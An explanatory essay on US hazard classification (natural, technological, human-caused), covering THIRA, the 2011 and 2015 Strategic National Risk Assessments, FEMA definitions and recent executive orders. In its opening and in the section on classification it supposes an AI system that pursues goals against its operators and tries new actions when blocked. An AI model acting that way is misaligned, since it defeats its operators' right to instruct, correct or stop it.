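# Natural, technological and human-caused hazards in US risk assessment, and where an AI system acting against its operators fits

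## How US emergency management decides what to prepare for

US federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments share the work of preparing for disasters, responding to them and rebuilding afterwards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the federal work, writes planning guidance and distributes much of the money. Planners sort hazards into three categories: natural, such as floods and earthquakes; technological, such as dam failures and chemical releases; and human-caused, such as terrorist attacks.

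An AI system that pursues a goal against its operator's wishes is hard to place in this scheme. The operator is the person or organization that runs the system and has the right to instruct, correct or stop it. Such a system is a technology that has failed its owners, which suggests the technological category, but unlike a dam or a chlorine tank, it chooses actions for their effect and tries others when the first ones fail. How much its category matters depends on what planners do with a hazard after classifying it.

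### Risk, hazards and threats

Risk has a fixed meaning in emergency management. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)*, a state summary of the FEMA process of that name, defines it as the potential for an unwanted outcome, based on an incident's likelihood and consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A flood that happens about once in 50 years and does $100 million of damage costs an average of $2 million a year, as does an industrial accident that happens once in 1,000 years and does $2 billion of damage. Few emergency managers would prepare for these events in the same way, since the accident could overwhelm every hospital within reach and the flood might not.

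A hazard is a source of harm, such as a river that floods or a tank of chlorine. "Threat" is a looser word. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* uses it for any indication of potential harm to life, information or operations, among other things, and applies it to both hurricanes and terrorism. Many planners use "threat" only for intentional harm, and "threats and hazards" for all sources of harm.

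All-hazards planning means that a community builds one set of abilities for whatever happens, instead of a separate apparatus for each kind of disaster. It assumes that the consequences of disasters resemble one another more than the causes do. For example, people who have fled their homes need cots and food whether a flood or a chemical cloud drove them out. Bob Fenton, then FEMA's acting head, also argued in CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026) that nobody knows what is coming next, so "we need to prepare for all hazards here." The approach works less well where a cause brings needs of its own, such as decontamination, because teams trained for that are of little use in a blizzard.

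### From a presidential directive to a list of capabilities

The present system dates from March 2011, when President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8), ordering his administration to write a National Preparedness Goal, build a system for reaching it and report on progress every year. The Goal, as FEMA restates it, is a secure and resilient nation that can deal with the most serious threats and hazards before, during and after an incident.

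The Goal divides this work into five mission areas:

- Prevention, which in the Goal means stopping terrorism and nothing wider.
- Protection, or securing people and assets against attacks and disasters.
- Mitigation, or cutting losses in advance, for instance by moving houses out of a floodplain.
- Response, or saving lives and meeting basic needs once an incident has begun.
- Recovery, or restoring what the incident broke.

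The mission areas include 32 core capabilities, which are the things the country must be able to do. Examples are mass care services (shelter, food, reuniting families) and cybersecurity. Three capabilities, including "planning" and "public information and warning", apply to all five areas.

The National Preparedness Goal refers to the greatest risks. To identify them at the national level, the US government compared homeland security risks in the Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), made in 2011 and revised in 2015. The SNRA covered events large enough to test the whole nation's preparedness. The Goal cites the wide range of serious risks found in the SNRA as a reason for an all-hazards, capability-based approach to preparedness.

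States, cities, tribes and territories use the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) to choose which threats and hazards to assess and to set their own targets for the core capabilities. FEMA then draws on the results for the yearly report that PPD-8 requires.

### The THIRA steps, and one county's chemical release

FEMA published its first guide to the THIRA method in April 2012 and has rewritten the method twice since. The second edition, *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* (2013), had four steps and added an estimate of the resources a community would need. The third, *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide (CPG) 201* (2018), has three steps and standard wording for impacts and targets, so that FEMA can compare numbers from different places. It also covers a companion exercise, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR), in which a community measures itself against its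 targets. Communities complete the THIRA every three years and the SPR every year, according to *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review*, an overview from the Bay Area branch of the Urban Area Security Initiative (UASI), a federal grant program for high-risk cities.

FEMA's reporting rules apply to states, territories, urban areas and tribes that take certain grants. A single county usually doesn't have to do a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), but Idaho's Office of Emergency Management (IOEM) encourages counties to complete one and has written a local guide. Suppose that Alder County, a fictional county of 120,000 people with a river and a rail yard, decides to do one.

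In step 1, the county's emergency manager chooses the threats and hazards, using past records, forecasts and the opinions of people who know the local plants and pipelines. The long list has a river flood, an ice storm, a cyberattack on the dispatch center and a chlorine release from a rail tank car. The manager then keeps only the items that would strain at least one core capability more than anything else on the list would. The flood stays because it would fill the most shelter beds, and the cyberattack stays because it would put the most strain on the county's cybersecurity. The chlorine release stays because it would put the heaviest load on environmental response, the capability that covers hazardous materials and decontamination. The ice storm would need fewer beds than the flood and is not the most demanding event for any other capability, so the manager drops it, even though it is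 the event most likely to happen next winter.

In step 2, the manager gives each hazard context by writing a scenario, because an entry such as "chemical release" is too vague to plan from. For example, a tank car ruptures in the rail yard at 2 p.m. on a school day, with a light wind blowing toward town. The manager then estimates the impacts in FEMA's standard terms: 9,000 people need a warning, 4,000 have to leave, and 250 need decontamination. A different hour or wind would change every figure, so whoever writes the scenario has considerable influence over the result.

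**The third step is to set capability targets.** Each target combines an impact, an objective and a time limit. Alder County might aim to warn all 9,000 people within 15 minutes of learning of the release, and to finish decontaminating 250 people within two hours. The targets describe what the county plans to achieve over time, not necessarily what it can do today.

The county compares its current capability with its target in the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR). Suppose it can decontaminate 90 people in two hours, 160 short of its target. It must then trace the gap to planning, organization, equipment, training or exercises. If the cause is that it has only one team and one trailer, it can buy another trailer and train another team, or sign a mutual-aid agreement with its neighbors. The county also records the capability it gained and lost over the year and what grants contributed.

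Once the list of hazards is settled, likelihood has little effect on the targets. Alder County doesn't multiply the 250 people by the chance of a derailment, so its target would be the same if the release were ten times rarer. The cause doesn't affect the decontamination target either, since 250 people need washing whether a valve corroded or somebody opened it. Cause does affect other capabilities, such as investigating attacks. It also affects the scenario, because a person who opens the valve on purpose can wait until the wind will carry the release toward more people.

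The hazards that US communities consider most likely can differ from those they expect to strain their capabilities most. FEMA reports that in submissions from 2019 to 2023, communities named cyberattacks, pandemics, floods, earthquakes and active shooters as the most likely events, with cyberattacks always first. In 2023, earthquakes and hurricanes led the list of events that would most stress their capabilities, and four of the top five were natural hazards. The same report's summary describes AI only as a tool that people use, one that helps determined adversaries do more damage and could lower the barrier for amateurs who want chemical or biological weapons.

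### The other risk assessment

Many of the same officials also produce a hazard identification and risk assessment, or HIRA, whose name is easily confused with THIRA. The HIRA is part of the hazard mitigation plan a community needs to get certain FEMA grants. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024) compares the two assessments. FEMA paid for the study, and the researchers work at a research center that the RAND Corporation runs for DHS. They reviewed assessments from states, cities, tribes and territories and heard from 259 people in interviews and listening sessions.

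| | THIRA | HIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find what most stresses the community's capabilities | Find what could damage its assets, infrastructure and lifelines |
| Hazards it must cover | Natural, technological and human-caused | Natural only, though some communities add others |
| What follows | Capability targets, then a yearly SPR to find gaps | A mitigation plan with measures to reduce losses |

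In its HIRA, Alder County would map the floodplain, count the houses in it and plan to raise or remove some of them, but it could leave out the chlorine car. So a hazard's category determines whether one of the two assessments must cover it.

The lists still overlap a good deal. In ten of the 15 states that Barnosky and colleagues reviewed, the two documents had at least half their hazards in common. On average, each state spent over 2,000 hours a year on them. The benefit is less clear. Respondents to a survey after the assessments reported using the THIRA widely for planning and exercises, but state and local officials frequently said in interviews that they used it only to secure grants. FEMA staff said that many jurisdictions submit solid data, but that a significant share guess or even manipulate the figures. A THIRA target is therefore better evidence of what a community told FEMA than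 of what it is ready for.

The researchers found that FEMA designed neither process to anticipate events that differ from historical conditions, and that fewer than half the HIRAs in their sample dealt with future or emerging hazards. They were mainly concerned with climate change, but the problem is worse for a hazard with no local record. Step 1 of the THIRA allows forecasts and expert judgment alongside experience, so participants can include such a hazard, but only if one of them thinks of it.

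### FEMA in late 2026

Federal preparedness grants probably still carry the THIRA requirement in October 2026, despite a difficult two years, though the evidence is not conclusive. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 requires a yearly preparedness report from any state or territory that takes DHS preparedness money. In February 2026 FEMA announced that it would extend the annual THIRA and SPR reporting without change and took comments until April 13, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Surveys States on Disaster Prep* (2026), a digest of the official notice. The main grant program behind the reporting is also still running, with applications for DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) due on July 24.

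FEMA itself has become smaller and less settled. President Donald Trump talked of abolishing it in January 2025. By September 2026, David Richardson, who had run FEMA for much of 2025 and tried to cut it down, was telling reporters that it would not be abolished (NPR, *He tried to eliminate FEMA*, 2026). Its staff fell 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300 (Frank, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, 2026). FEMA had also rescinded its strategic plan and was waiting for a confirmed administrator before writing another. The Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as administrator in August 2026.

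Hamilton's largest task is dealing with proposals from the FEMA Review Council, which Trump created by executive order in January 2025. The council approved its final report on May 7, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The council recommends simpler payments to disaster survivors, a higher threshold for federal help, a smaller federal flood insurance program and more responsibility for the states, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026). The changes would take two to three years, and at least half of the recommendations need action by Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response*, 2026). A House committee passed a separate FEMA reform bill in 2025, but it was still waiting for a floor vote in mid-July 2026 (Davidson, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*,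 2026). Frank noted in August that Trump had not commented publicly on the council's report.

One of the council's less conspicuous proposals could matter most for what places prepare for. The council wants to encourage states and localities to adopt national capability standards, and standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a bulletin for special districts (local bodies that run services such as water supply or fire protection). At present Alder County would write its own scenario and its own figure for decontamination. National standards could replace such local figures or sit beside them. If they replaced them, the choice of hazards would depend more on what the people writing the standards had in mind than it does now, and less on what a county's emergency manager can imagine.

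## The three categories and their definitions

The 2011 Strategic National-level Risk Assessment (SNRA) gave the three categories their most exact official form. The Secretary of Homeland Security led the assessment, with help from intelligence and law enforcement officials. Draft terms of reference in the Department of Homeland Security's *SNRA* allowed four weeks for the work, so that the results could inform the National Preparedness Goal, due on September 25.

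The planners intended to cover natural hazards (including pandemics), "potential industrial accidents" and terrorism, including hostile acts in cyberspace. In a footnote, they grouped terrorism and cyberattacks together "for the purposes of this assessment" and called the group adversarial or human-caused. The grouping seems to have been a practical way to sort a list under a deadline.

### The 23 events of 2011

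The Department of Homeland Security's public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 national-level events. Nine are natural, four are technological/accidental and ten are adversarial/human-caused. Many have a threshold, a minimum loss below which an event doesn't count.

| Category | Event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Flood, earthquake, hurricane or wildfire | More than $100 million in direct economic losses |
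| Natural | Influenza pandemic | A severe outbreak that makes 25% of the population ill |
| Technological | Dam failure | One death |
| Technological | Accidental contamination of food | 100 hospitalizations and a multi-state response |
| Technological | Release of a toxic chemical | One death off the site, or one death anywhere if people nearby must evacuate or shelter |
| Technological | Reactor accident | Core damage that releases radiation |
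| Human-caused | Cyberattack on data | $1 billion in economic losses |
| Human-caused | Cyberattack with physical effects | One death or $100 million in economic losses |
| Human-caused | Armed assault | One death or injury |
| Human-caused | Nuclear terrorism | None |

The other natural events listed are foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, space weather, a tsunami on the Pacific coast and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest. The other human-caused events are an aircraft crashed into a target, a bombing, the poisoning of the food supply, and attacks with biological, chemical or radiological materials.

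The thresholds differ between hazards. A flood that kills 20 people and does $80 million of damage doesn't meet its threshold, but a dam failure that kills one person does, regardless of the damage. The department set the figures using expert judgment and the data it had, with dollars for some events and casualties for others, and it declined to treat the two as equivalent. It set no minimum for some events because even one with few deaths and small losses might have a serious psychological effect on the whole country.

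The number of entries in each category reflects how finely the officials divided it, and indicates very little about how much harm to expect. The technological category has four entries. The human-caused category has ten, partly because the department split attacks by weapon, whereas every large flood in the country shares a single entry.

The department also considered only known threats and hazards with an explicit connection to homeland security missions. That excluded cancer and car accidents, even though they kill many people every year. An event also needed a distinct beginning and end, which excluded border violations, drug trafficking, and economic and environmental trends. The list therefore includes dam failure but not the gradual decay of the country's dams. The department wanted later editions to cover trends, and it expected that aging infrastructure might make accidents more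 frequent. Under the 2011 rules, however, even a very large harm would have been left out if it had built up over years with no identifiable first day.

The department didn't claim that its list was complete. Participants suggested electric grid failure, plant disease and transportation system failure for later editions, and the department advised local planners to consider other kinds of accidents and attacks. The 2015 revision added some of these.

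### Six kinds of harm and no total

The SNRA team estimated the frequency and consequences of each event. They used frequency instead of yearly probability because some events can happen several times a year. The estimates came from existing government models, historical records, published research and expert judgment, and each included a best guess with low and high bounds.

The team considered six kinds of harm:

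- loss of life
- injuries and illnesses
- direct economic costs
- social displacement
- psychological distress
- environmental impact

The SNRA kept the different types of consequences separate throughout. For example, a hypothetical event that happens once in 20 years, kills 400 people and costs $2 billion averages 20 deaths and $100 million a year, and the SNRA's approach keeps those two figures separate. Adding them would require putting a dollar value on a life, and including other harms would require doing the same for distress or a polluted river. The Department of Homeland Security judged it infeasible to merge all the consequences into one measure and left officials to weigh them.

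FEMA made the opposite choice in its National Risk Index, which gives every US county a single score, relative to other counties, for its risk from 18 natural hazards. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, explains that the index states expected yearly losses of buildings, crops and people in dollars, then adjusts for how vulnerable and how resilient each community is. A single score makes counties easy to rank but hides the judgments behind it, and GAO found that FEMA hadn't consistently tested how much the results depend on choices of method. The SNRA's separate columns are harder to use, but they let readers see the trade-offs.

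The SNRA team deliberately compared events only to within an order of magnitude, or a factor of about ten. At that precision, an event averaging 20 deaths a year is too close to one averaging 60 to rank, but clearly different from one averaging 2,000. Where the data were too limited even for this, as with the frequency of severe space weather, the team described the event in words instead of comparing it numerically.

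This caution was sensible for events that may never have happened in the United States, but it doesn't fill a gap in the underlying data. The department warned that estimates based on historical records might miss rare, very severe events, and that this was "particularly true for technological/accidental hazards." A few decades of ordinary chemical spills contain little information about the worst possible spill. This matters to anyone who wants to classify a new and potentially severe hazard as "technological", because the department trusted its record of extreme events least in that category. The SNRA had a separate problem with attacks, since its method didn't model terrorists who change tactics in response to defenses.

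Outsiders can't check much of this because the government classified most of the results. The public summary contains the list of events, the thresholds, a description of the method and some general findings. These include that a virulent influenza pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, and that many of the events could happen more than once in ten years. The summary has no table of frequencies and no ranking, so readers can see how officials sorted the events in 2011 but can't tell how the technological category as a whole compared with the others.

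### FEMA's definitions

The SNRA's public summary doesn't define the three categories in general terms. FEMA does so on a training page, FEMA's *The Three Types of Threats and Hazards*:

- Natural hazards result from acts of nature.
- Technological hazards result from accidents or from failures of systems and structures.
- Human-caused incidents result from the intentional actions of an adversary.

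In this classification, "human-caused" means an attack. The label is misleading because people also cause most technological disasters, for example by mislabeling a tank or putting off an inspection. The SNRA's longer name, "adversarial/human-caused", is clearer.

FEMA's technological category is also a little wider than the SNRA's. The entries for all four technological events in the 2011 list begin with the words "accidental conditions". FEMA's definition covers "accidents or the failures of systems and structures", so a failure seems to be enough by itself. Suppose a company knows that its dam is unsound, decides that repairs cost too much, and loses the dam in the next storm. People could dispute whether that was an accident, but it would fit FEMA's definition either way because a structure failed.

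The three definitions classify hazards by the source of the harm and by whether an adversary intended it. "Natural" is defined by source. "Human-caused", as FEMA uses it, is defined mostly by intent. "Technological" depends on both, since it covers failures of things people built, provided that no adversary made them fail.

Neither FEMA nor the SNRA's authors set the scheme out as a procedure, but one can be reconstructed from the definitions and the list of events:

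1. Did an adversary bring the event about on purpose? If so, it is human-caused, whatever material or machine the adversary used.
2. If not, was there an accident, or did a system or structure fail? If so, it is technological.
3. If not, was it an act of nature? If so, it is natural.
4. If the answer is still no, the scheme has no category for it.

The order matters because some events fit more than one category. Anthrax occurs naturally, but the SNRA counts a deliberate release of a biological agent as human-caused, so intent has to be checked before source. A dam that bursts after a week of rain has both a natural and a structural cause, and the SNRA lists dam failure as technological, so structural failure has to be checked before natural causes. In Alder County, the chlorine release is technological if a valve corroded and human-caused if somebody opened it to hurt people.

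Under these definitions, nearly all of the 23 events fall in the category the SNRA gave them, but foot-and-mouth disease does not. The SNRA describes the event as an "unintentional introduction" of the virus into US livestock, for example in a traveler's luggage. That sounds like an accident, but the SNRA lists it as natural. It lists accidental contamination of food with *Salmonella* as technological, though *Salmonella* is as natural as the foot-and-mouth virus. The public summary doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a livestock disease spreads from herd to herd without further human help, while contaminated food reaches people through factories and trucks.

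Wildfire is also hard to classify, because the SNRA's description specifies the loss but not what started the fire. Under the procedure above, a fire started by a fallen power line would be technological, and arson might be human-caused, yet the list has only one wildfire entry, which is classed as natural. This makes it hard for an analyst to count natural disasters and accidents separately.

The scheme also has no category for deliberate harm by someone who isn't an adversary. Suppose the operator of a dam above Alder County opens the spillway to keep the dam from bursting, and the water ruins 40 farms. The operator acted on purpose but isn't an adversary, so the answer to question 1 is no. There was no accident, and the spillway worked as designed. The rain was natural, but those farms flooded because of the operator's decision. In practice the county would call it a flood and respond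 accordingly, and the operator can telephone the farmers first, so the missing category does little harm.

An AI system that acts against its operator is a harder case of the same problem. Question 1 requires both intent and an adversary, and the DHS definition of an adversary lists individuals, groups, organizations and governments. Someone could accept that the system acts on purpose but deny that it fits this definition. The procedure would then move to question 2 and class the system as a technological hazard, along with failures of dams and chlorine tanks.

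### Attacks that use technology

Federal officials had already faced this kind of classification problem with cyberattacks. The SNRA classifies them as human-caused because of the attacker's intent. Four months after the department published its summary, FEMA issued a toolkit for the first edition of its *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Guide* (2012). The toolkit's reading list has separate headings for human-caused and technological incidents. Works on terrorism are under the human-caused heading, and the only two documents under the technological heading are about cybersecurity.

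The reading list is weak evidence of how FEMA defines the categories, because its compiler may simply have put computer documents under technological hazards. Computer security also covers more than attacks, since systems crash on their own. Still, FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which had just called cyberattacks adversarial. When a hazard involves both a machine and a deliberate act, people in the same department can classify it differently depending on which they notice first.

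The SNRA specifies a type of attacker in eight of its ten human-caused events, but not in the two cyberattack events. The eight definitions begin with "a hostile non-state actor(s)", which excludes foreign governments, and then describe an act such as acquiring and releasing a chemical agent. A cyberattack on data, by contrast, is defined as one that seriously compromises the integrity or availability of data and causes at least $1 billion in losses. The cyberattack definitions probably omit the actor because governments, as well as criminals and terrorists, carry out cyberattacks, and because attackers are hard to identify. The category's name still implies an adversary, but a planner could establish that the described damage had occurred and met the threshold without knowing who was behind it.

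### The split before 2011

Federal texts had been dividing emergencies by cause for decades, though not always into three categories. *Executive Order 12148*, which President Jimmy Carter issued in July 1979 to move the emergency functions of several agencies into FEMA, listed four. It defined a civil emergency as any "accidental, natural, man-caused, or wartime emergency", or the threat of one, that could do substantial harm to people or property. Since the order listed "man-caused" separately from "accidental" and "wartime", the term presumably meant deliberate acts short of war, though the order doesn't define it. The duties Carter gave FEMA's director support this reading, since they include preparation for the consequences of major terrorist incidents, along with dam safety and warning systems for natural and nuclear disasters.

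The word "technological" was in use by 1988. In November of that year, President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12656 assigned preparedness duties for national security emergencies. It defined these as any occurrence "including natural disaster, military attack, technological emergency, or other emergency" that seriously threatens national security, according to the text reproduced by WBDG, an online guide to building design. FEMA's director was to advise the National Security Council on matters including "technological disasters", according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The order thus covered natural disasters, attacks and technological emergencies more than 20 years before the SNRA. It also included "other emergency", a catch-all that FEMA's three definitions lack, so an event that fitted none of the named kinds could still qualify if it seriously threatened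 national security.

Congress used two categories in 1994, when it added Title VI, on emergency preparedness, to the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The definition, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes a hazard an emergency or disaster that results from either a natural disaster or "an accidental or man-caused event." A ruptured chlorine tank and a bombed one therefore fall into the same category, and a lawyer applying that title doesn't have to decide whether anybody meant harm. The definition applies only to that title, so it doesn't settle how other federal programs treat accidents and attacks. Its list of natural disasters includes "fire" without mentioning the cause, so the SNRA's vagueness about wildfire had a precedent.

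Some guidance also divided hazards into two categories, natural and manmade. The reading list in FEMA's 2012 toolkit includes a 2003 guide to planning for "manmade hazards" and a 2010 task force report that urged governments to identify both natural and manmade risks. PPD-8, in the sentence the SNRA quotes as its mandate, gives terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic natural disasters as examples of the greatest threats. None of these is an accident, but the SNRA's planners included "potential industrial accidents" in their terms of reference.

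The three categories used in 2011 drew on older material, but no law had fixed them, and accidents have changed category more than any other hazard. Carter gave accidents their own category, Congress merged them with deliberate acts, and the SNRA separated them again. These texts had different purposes. A law that authorizes shelters and warning systems has less use for a distinction about intent than an assessment that has to estimate how often terrorists will strike. "Technological" is a working label whose scope officials have changed before and could change again.

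### "Natural and malign risks"

President Trump may have begun to redraw the categories again in March 2025. In the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), he told his national security adviser to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register that identifies and quantifies "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users." The figures are meant to inform intelligence agencies, private and state investment, and federal budget priorities, and officials must review the register at least every four years.

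Read literally, "natural" covers hurricanes and "malign" covers attacks, but neither word covers a dam that fails because its owner neglected it or a software error that shuts down a pipeline. Earlier in the order, Trump gave cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples of risks, and none of these is an accident either. This is a strange omission for a register about infrastructure, which often breaks down by itself.

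The omission may not be deliberate. The order doesn't define either word, and "natural and malign" could be a loose way of saying "all kinds of". The *Efficiency through Local Preparedness Fact Sheet* (2025), which summarizes the order, gives this reading some support by describing the register as covering "risks to our national infrastructure", without either adjective. A fact sheet can't amend an order, but this one suggests that whoever wrote it didn't regard the two adjectives as a limit. The order also refers generally to "threats and hazards", which would ordinarily include accidents. I would give the order's operative sentence more weight than the fact sheet or this general phrase if officials had to choose what to fund, and less if they were only drawing up a first list.

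The order's wider aim is to change how the government prepares. Trump told officials to review national preparedness policies, including PPD-8 and Reagan's 1988 order, and "move away from an all-hazards approach". Vague categories matter less in all-hazards planning. If officials instead choose particular risks and direct money to them, a risk overlooked in the register could miss out on more funding.

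A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* (2025), pointed out that the United States had no single register of this kind when Trump signed the order. The National Risk Index has a similar name but covers only natural hazards. The order allowed 240 days to develop the register, which meant a deadline of November 14, 2025, according to another legal analysis, *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*.

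That date passed without a published register. The same order had called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, but the strategy came out about a year late, in June 2026. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) still describes the register as something to implement. Its stated goal is that "no adversary or hazard" should be able to hold the country at risk. This is another two-part division, but a broader one, because "hazard", unlike "natural", can include accidents.

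The strategy also calls for measuring risk through realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios," but it gives no test for telling these apart. A hazard with a long record of losses will easily count as realistic, while the status of one with little or no record will depend on who is judging. The SNRA had warned in 2011 that the country must also prepare for new hazards and for events worse than any in the past.

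The register was still in development on October 26, 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and infrastructure, released a new strategy. CISA plans to analyze infrastructure data and help the White House develop the register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* also describes CISA as supporting this work. There is no sign that the White House had published a register by December 2026, though officials could be keeping a draft classified or internal, as they did with most of the SNRA's results. Until the White House publishes a version, nobody outside the government can tell whether it includes accidents, or under which of the two adjectives.

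## What the technological category contains

The Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), published the year before the SNRA, has entries for natural, intentional and accidental hazards but none for technological hazards. It defines an accidental hazard as a source of harm or difficulty "created by negligence, error, or unintended failure."

The definition doesn't require a machine. Negligence and error are things people do, and only "unintended failure" could describe a structure or device that gives way by itself. A clerk who misreads a lab report and ships contaminated lettuce to 300 stores has created an accidental hazard, even if every truck and refrigerator worked perfectly.

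The Lexicon's example is a chemical storage tank in a loading area with no concrete barrier. The tank hasn't leaked and may never leak, but it is a hazard because somebody left out the barrier, which would presumably stop a truck from backing into it. Negligence would also cover a company that knowingly puts off repairs to an unsound dam, since the company doesn't want the dam to fail.

DHS wrote the Lexicon mainly for its own risk analysts and cautioned that guidance, regulations and statutes may use other definitions. The entry therefore can't settle what FEMA means by "technological". It is better evidence of what the SNRA team meant, because the DHS office that coordinated work on the Lexicon also carried out the SNRA a year later, and the SNRA's full label for the category is "technological/accidental".

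### Counting dam failures

The 2011 public summary left out frequencies, but a much longer account, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), gives them for accidents and most natural hazards. Those for attacks are still classified. FEMA prepared the longer account after taking over the project in 2014.

For dam failure, the analysts counted US failures from 1960 to 2009 that killed at least one person, using a list from the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that manages dams in the western states. If one dam's collapse caused another to fail, they counted the two as a single event.

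They then derived three frequencies from the list:

- The best estimate is 0.54 failures a year, the average over the whole period. That works out to about 27 fatal failures in 50 years.
- The high estimate is three a year, the most in any single year.
- The low estimate is 0.17 a year, or one failure in about six years, which was the longest gap between fatal failures.

The analysts estimated deaths in a similar way. The least deadly failure on the list killed one person, the average failure killed 17, and the worst killed 170. Multiplying the best estimates of frequency and deaths per failure gives about nine deaths a year. Multiplying the high estimates would give 510, but that would be a mistake, because the year with three failures needn't have been the year of the deadliest one. The analysts warned that high frequencies and high losses rarely occur together.

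The SNRA counts only dam failures that killed at least one person, so the lowest death toll is one and the list leaves out every failure that killed nobody. The averages imply about 460 deaths in all, more than a third of them from the worst failure. Without that failure, the average would fall from 17 deaths to about 11. The analysts had only historical examples of economic losses, and they left dam failure off their chart of direct economic risk.

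### Spills, bad food and reactors

The analysts used accident records for chemical releases and food contamination too, but not for reactors. The last column below shows the best estimate of frequency times the best estimate of deaths.

| Event | Basis | Events per year (low / best / high) | Deaths per event (low / best / high) | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food contamination | Outbreaks, 1998–2008 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 1.2 | 0 / 11 / 42 | 7 |
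| Chemical release | Accidents, 1994–2010 | 0.61 / 1.6 / 5 | 1 / 5 / 25 | 8 |
| Dam failure | Failures, 1960–2009 | 0.17 / 0.54 / 3 | 1 / 17 / 170 | 9 |
| Reactor accident | Mainly license renewal applications | 0.0062 / 0.0093 / 0.014 | 0 / 230 / 2,200 | 2 |

The events differ greatly in frequency and death toll. A fatal chemical release happens more than once a year and usually kills a few people, while the analysts expected a reactor accident to happen about once a century and kill hundreds. But the events' average yearly deaths are too close to rank, because the SNRA's estimates were meant to be accurate only within a factor of ten. Together the events average about 26 deaths a year. By the same calculation, hurricanes average about 50, earthquakes 100 and pandemic influenza more than 8,000.

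Officials can estimate the harm from an accident that has hardly ever happened, as they did for nuclear reactors. Reactor owners renewing a license give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates of how often the core might be damaged and what would follow. The SNRA analysts combined these estimates across a number of reactors in a simulation. Their best estimate of 230 deaths includes people who would die of cancer years later. The high estimate of 2,200 usually assumes a large, early release that leaves too little time to evacuate. Such a release is typically 10 to 100 times rarer than core damage. Only the low estimate of zero comes from an actual accident, the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

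This method has limits. The owners made their estimates to decide whether safety upgrades were worth the cost, not to compare reactors with hurricanes. The SNRA team also didn't explicitly consider a chain of disasters like the one at Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami led to a nuclear release, although some of the applications covered earthquakes and floods. The analysts checked their results by repeating the calculation with data from an older study of five plants, and got best estimates within a factor of ten of the first ones. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but both sets of data could omit the same kind of failure.

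### What a short record misses

The SNRA's 2011 summary warned that historical records might miss rare, very severe events, especially technological ones. For example, suppose a certain kind of dam disaster kills 10,000 people and happens once every 500 years on average. A 50-year record would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Yet it would cause an average of 20 deaths a year, more than twice the average the analysts calculated from all the dam failures they counted.

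The high estimates don't solve this, since for dams and chemicals they are the worst cases on record, and *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* cautions that these may fall short of a true worst case. The country had about 13,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people, but the record contains only about 27 fatal failures, so most of the possible failures have never been observed.

The gap is wider for chemicals. The SNRA's high estimate for a chemical release is 25 deaths, but models of a chlorine release in a crowded city project thousands of casualties, and some project hundreds of thousands. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The analysts knew about the larger figures, but the models don't estimate how likely such a release is. Researchers had studied the risk of transporting chemicals in detail, but the analysts could find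 no national estimate for catastrophic accidents at fixed plants. So they relied on the smaller, more frequent accidents that companies had reported since 1994.

One likely reason technological hazards are a special problem is that technology changes faster than rivers do. Short records can't be the whole reason, because the SNRA's flood record covers just 13 years, less than the chemical record and far less than the one for dams. A record of accidents from 1975 describes the equipment, staffing and rules of 1975. Since then, new regulations may have made a repeat less likely, while age may have made the same structure weaker. The analysts made a related point about solar storms: the features that might make today's power grid vulnerable are fairly recent, so no storm has really tested them. When a hazard depends on new equipment, even a long and accurate record may not describe the current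 risk.

### Mass migration as a technological hazard

In the revised SNRA, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* (2015), the technological category grew from four entries to ten, while the adversarial category stayed at ten. The additions are bridge failures, oil spills, pipeline failures, industrial fires and explosions, rail accidents with flammable cargo and, less predictably, a surge of migrants across a land or sea border.

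According to a footnote, this is because mass migration belongs to the class of "human-caused unintentional events", which the 2015 team labeled technological/accidental "for consistency with the 2011 SNRA." "Human-caused" has its ordinary meaning here, although as a category name it refers to attacks. The team therefore saw the technological category as one for events that people cause unintentionally.

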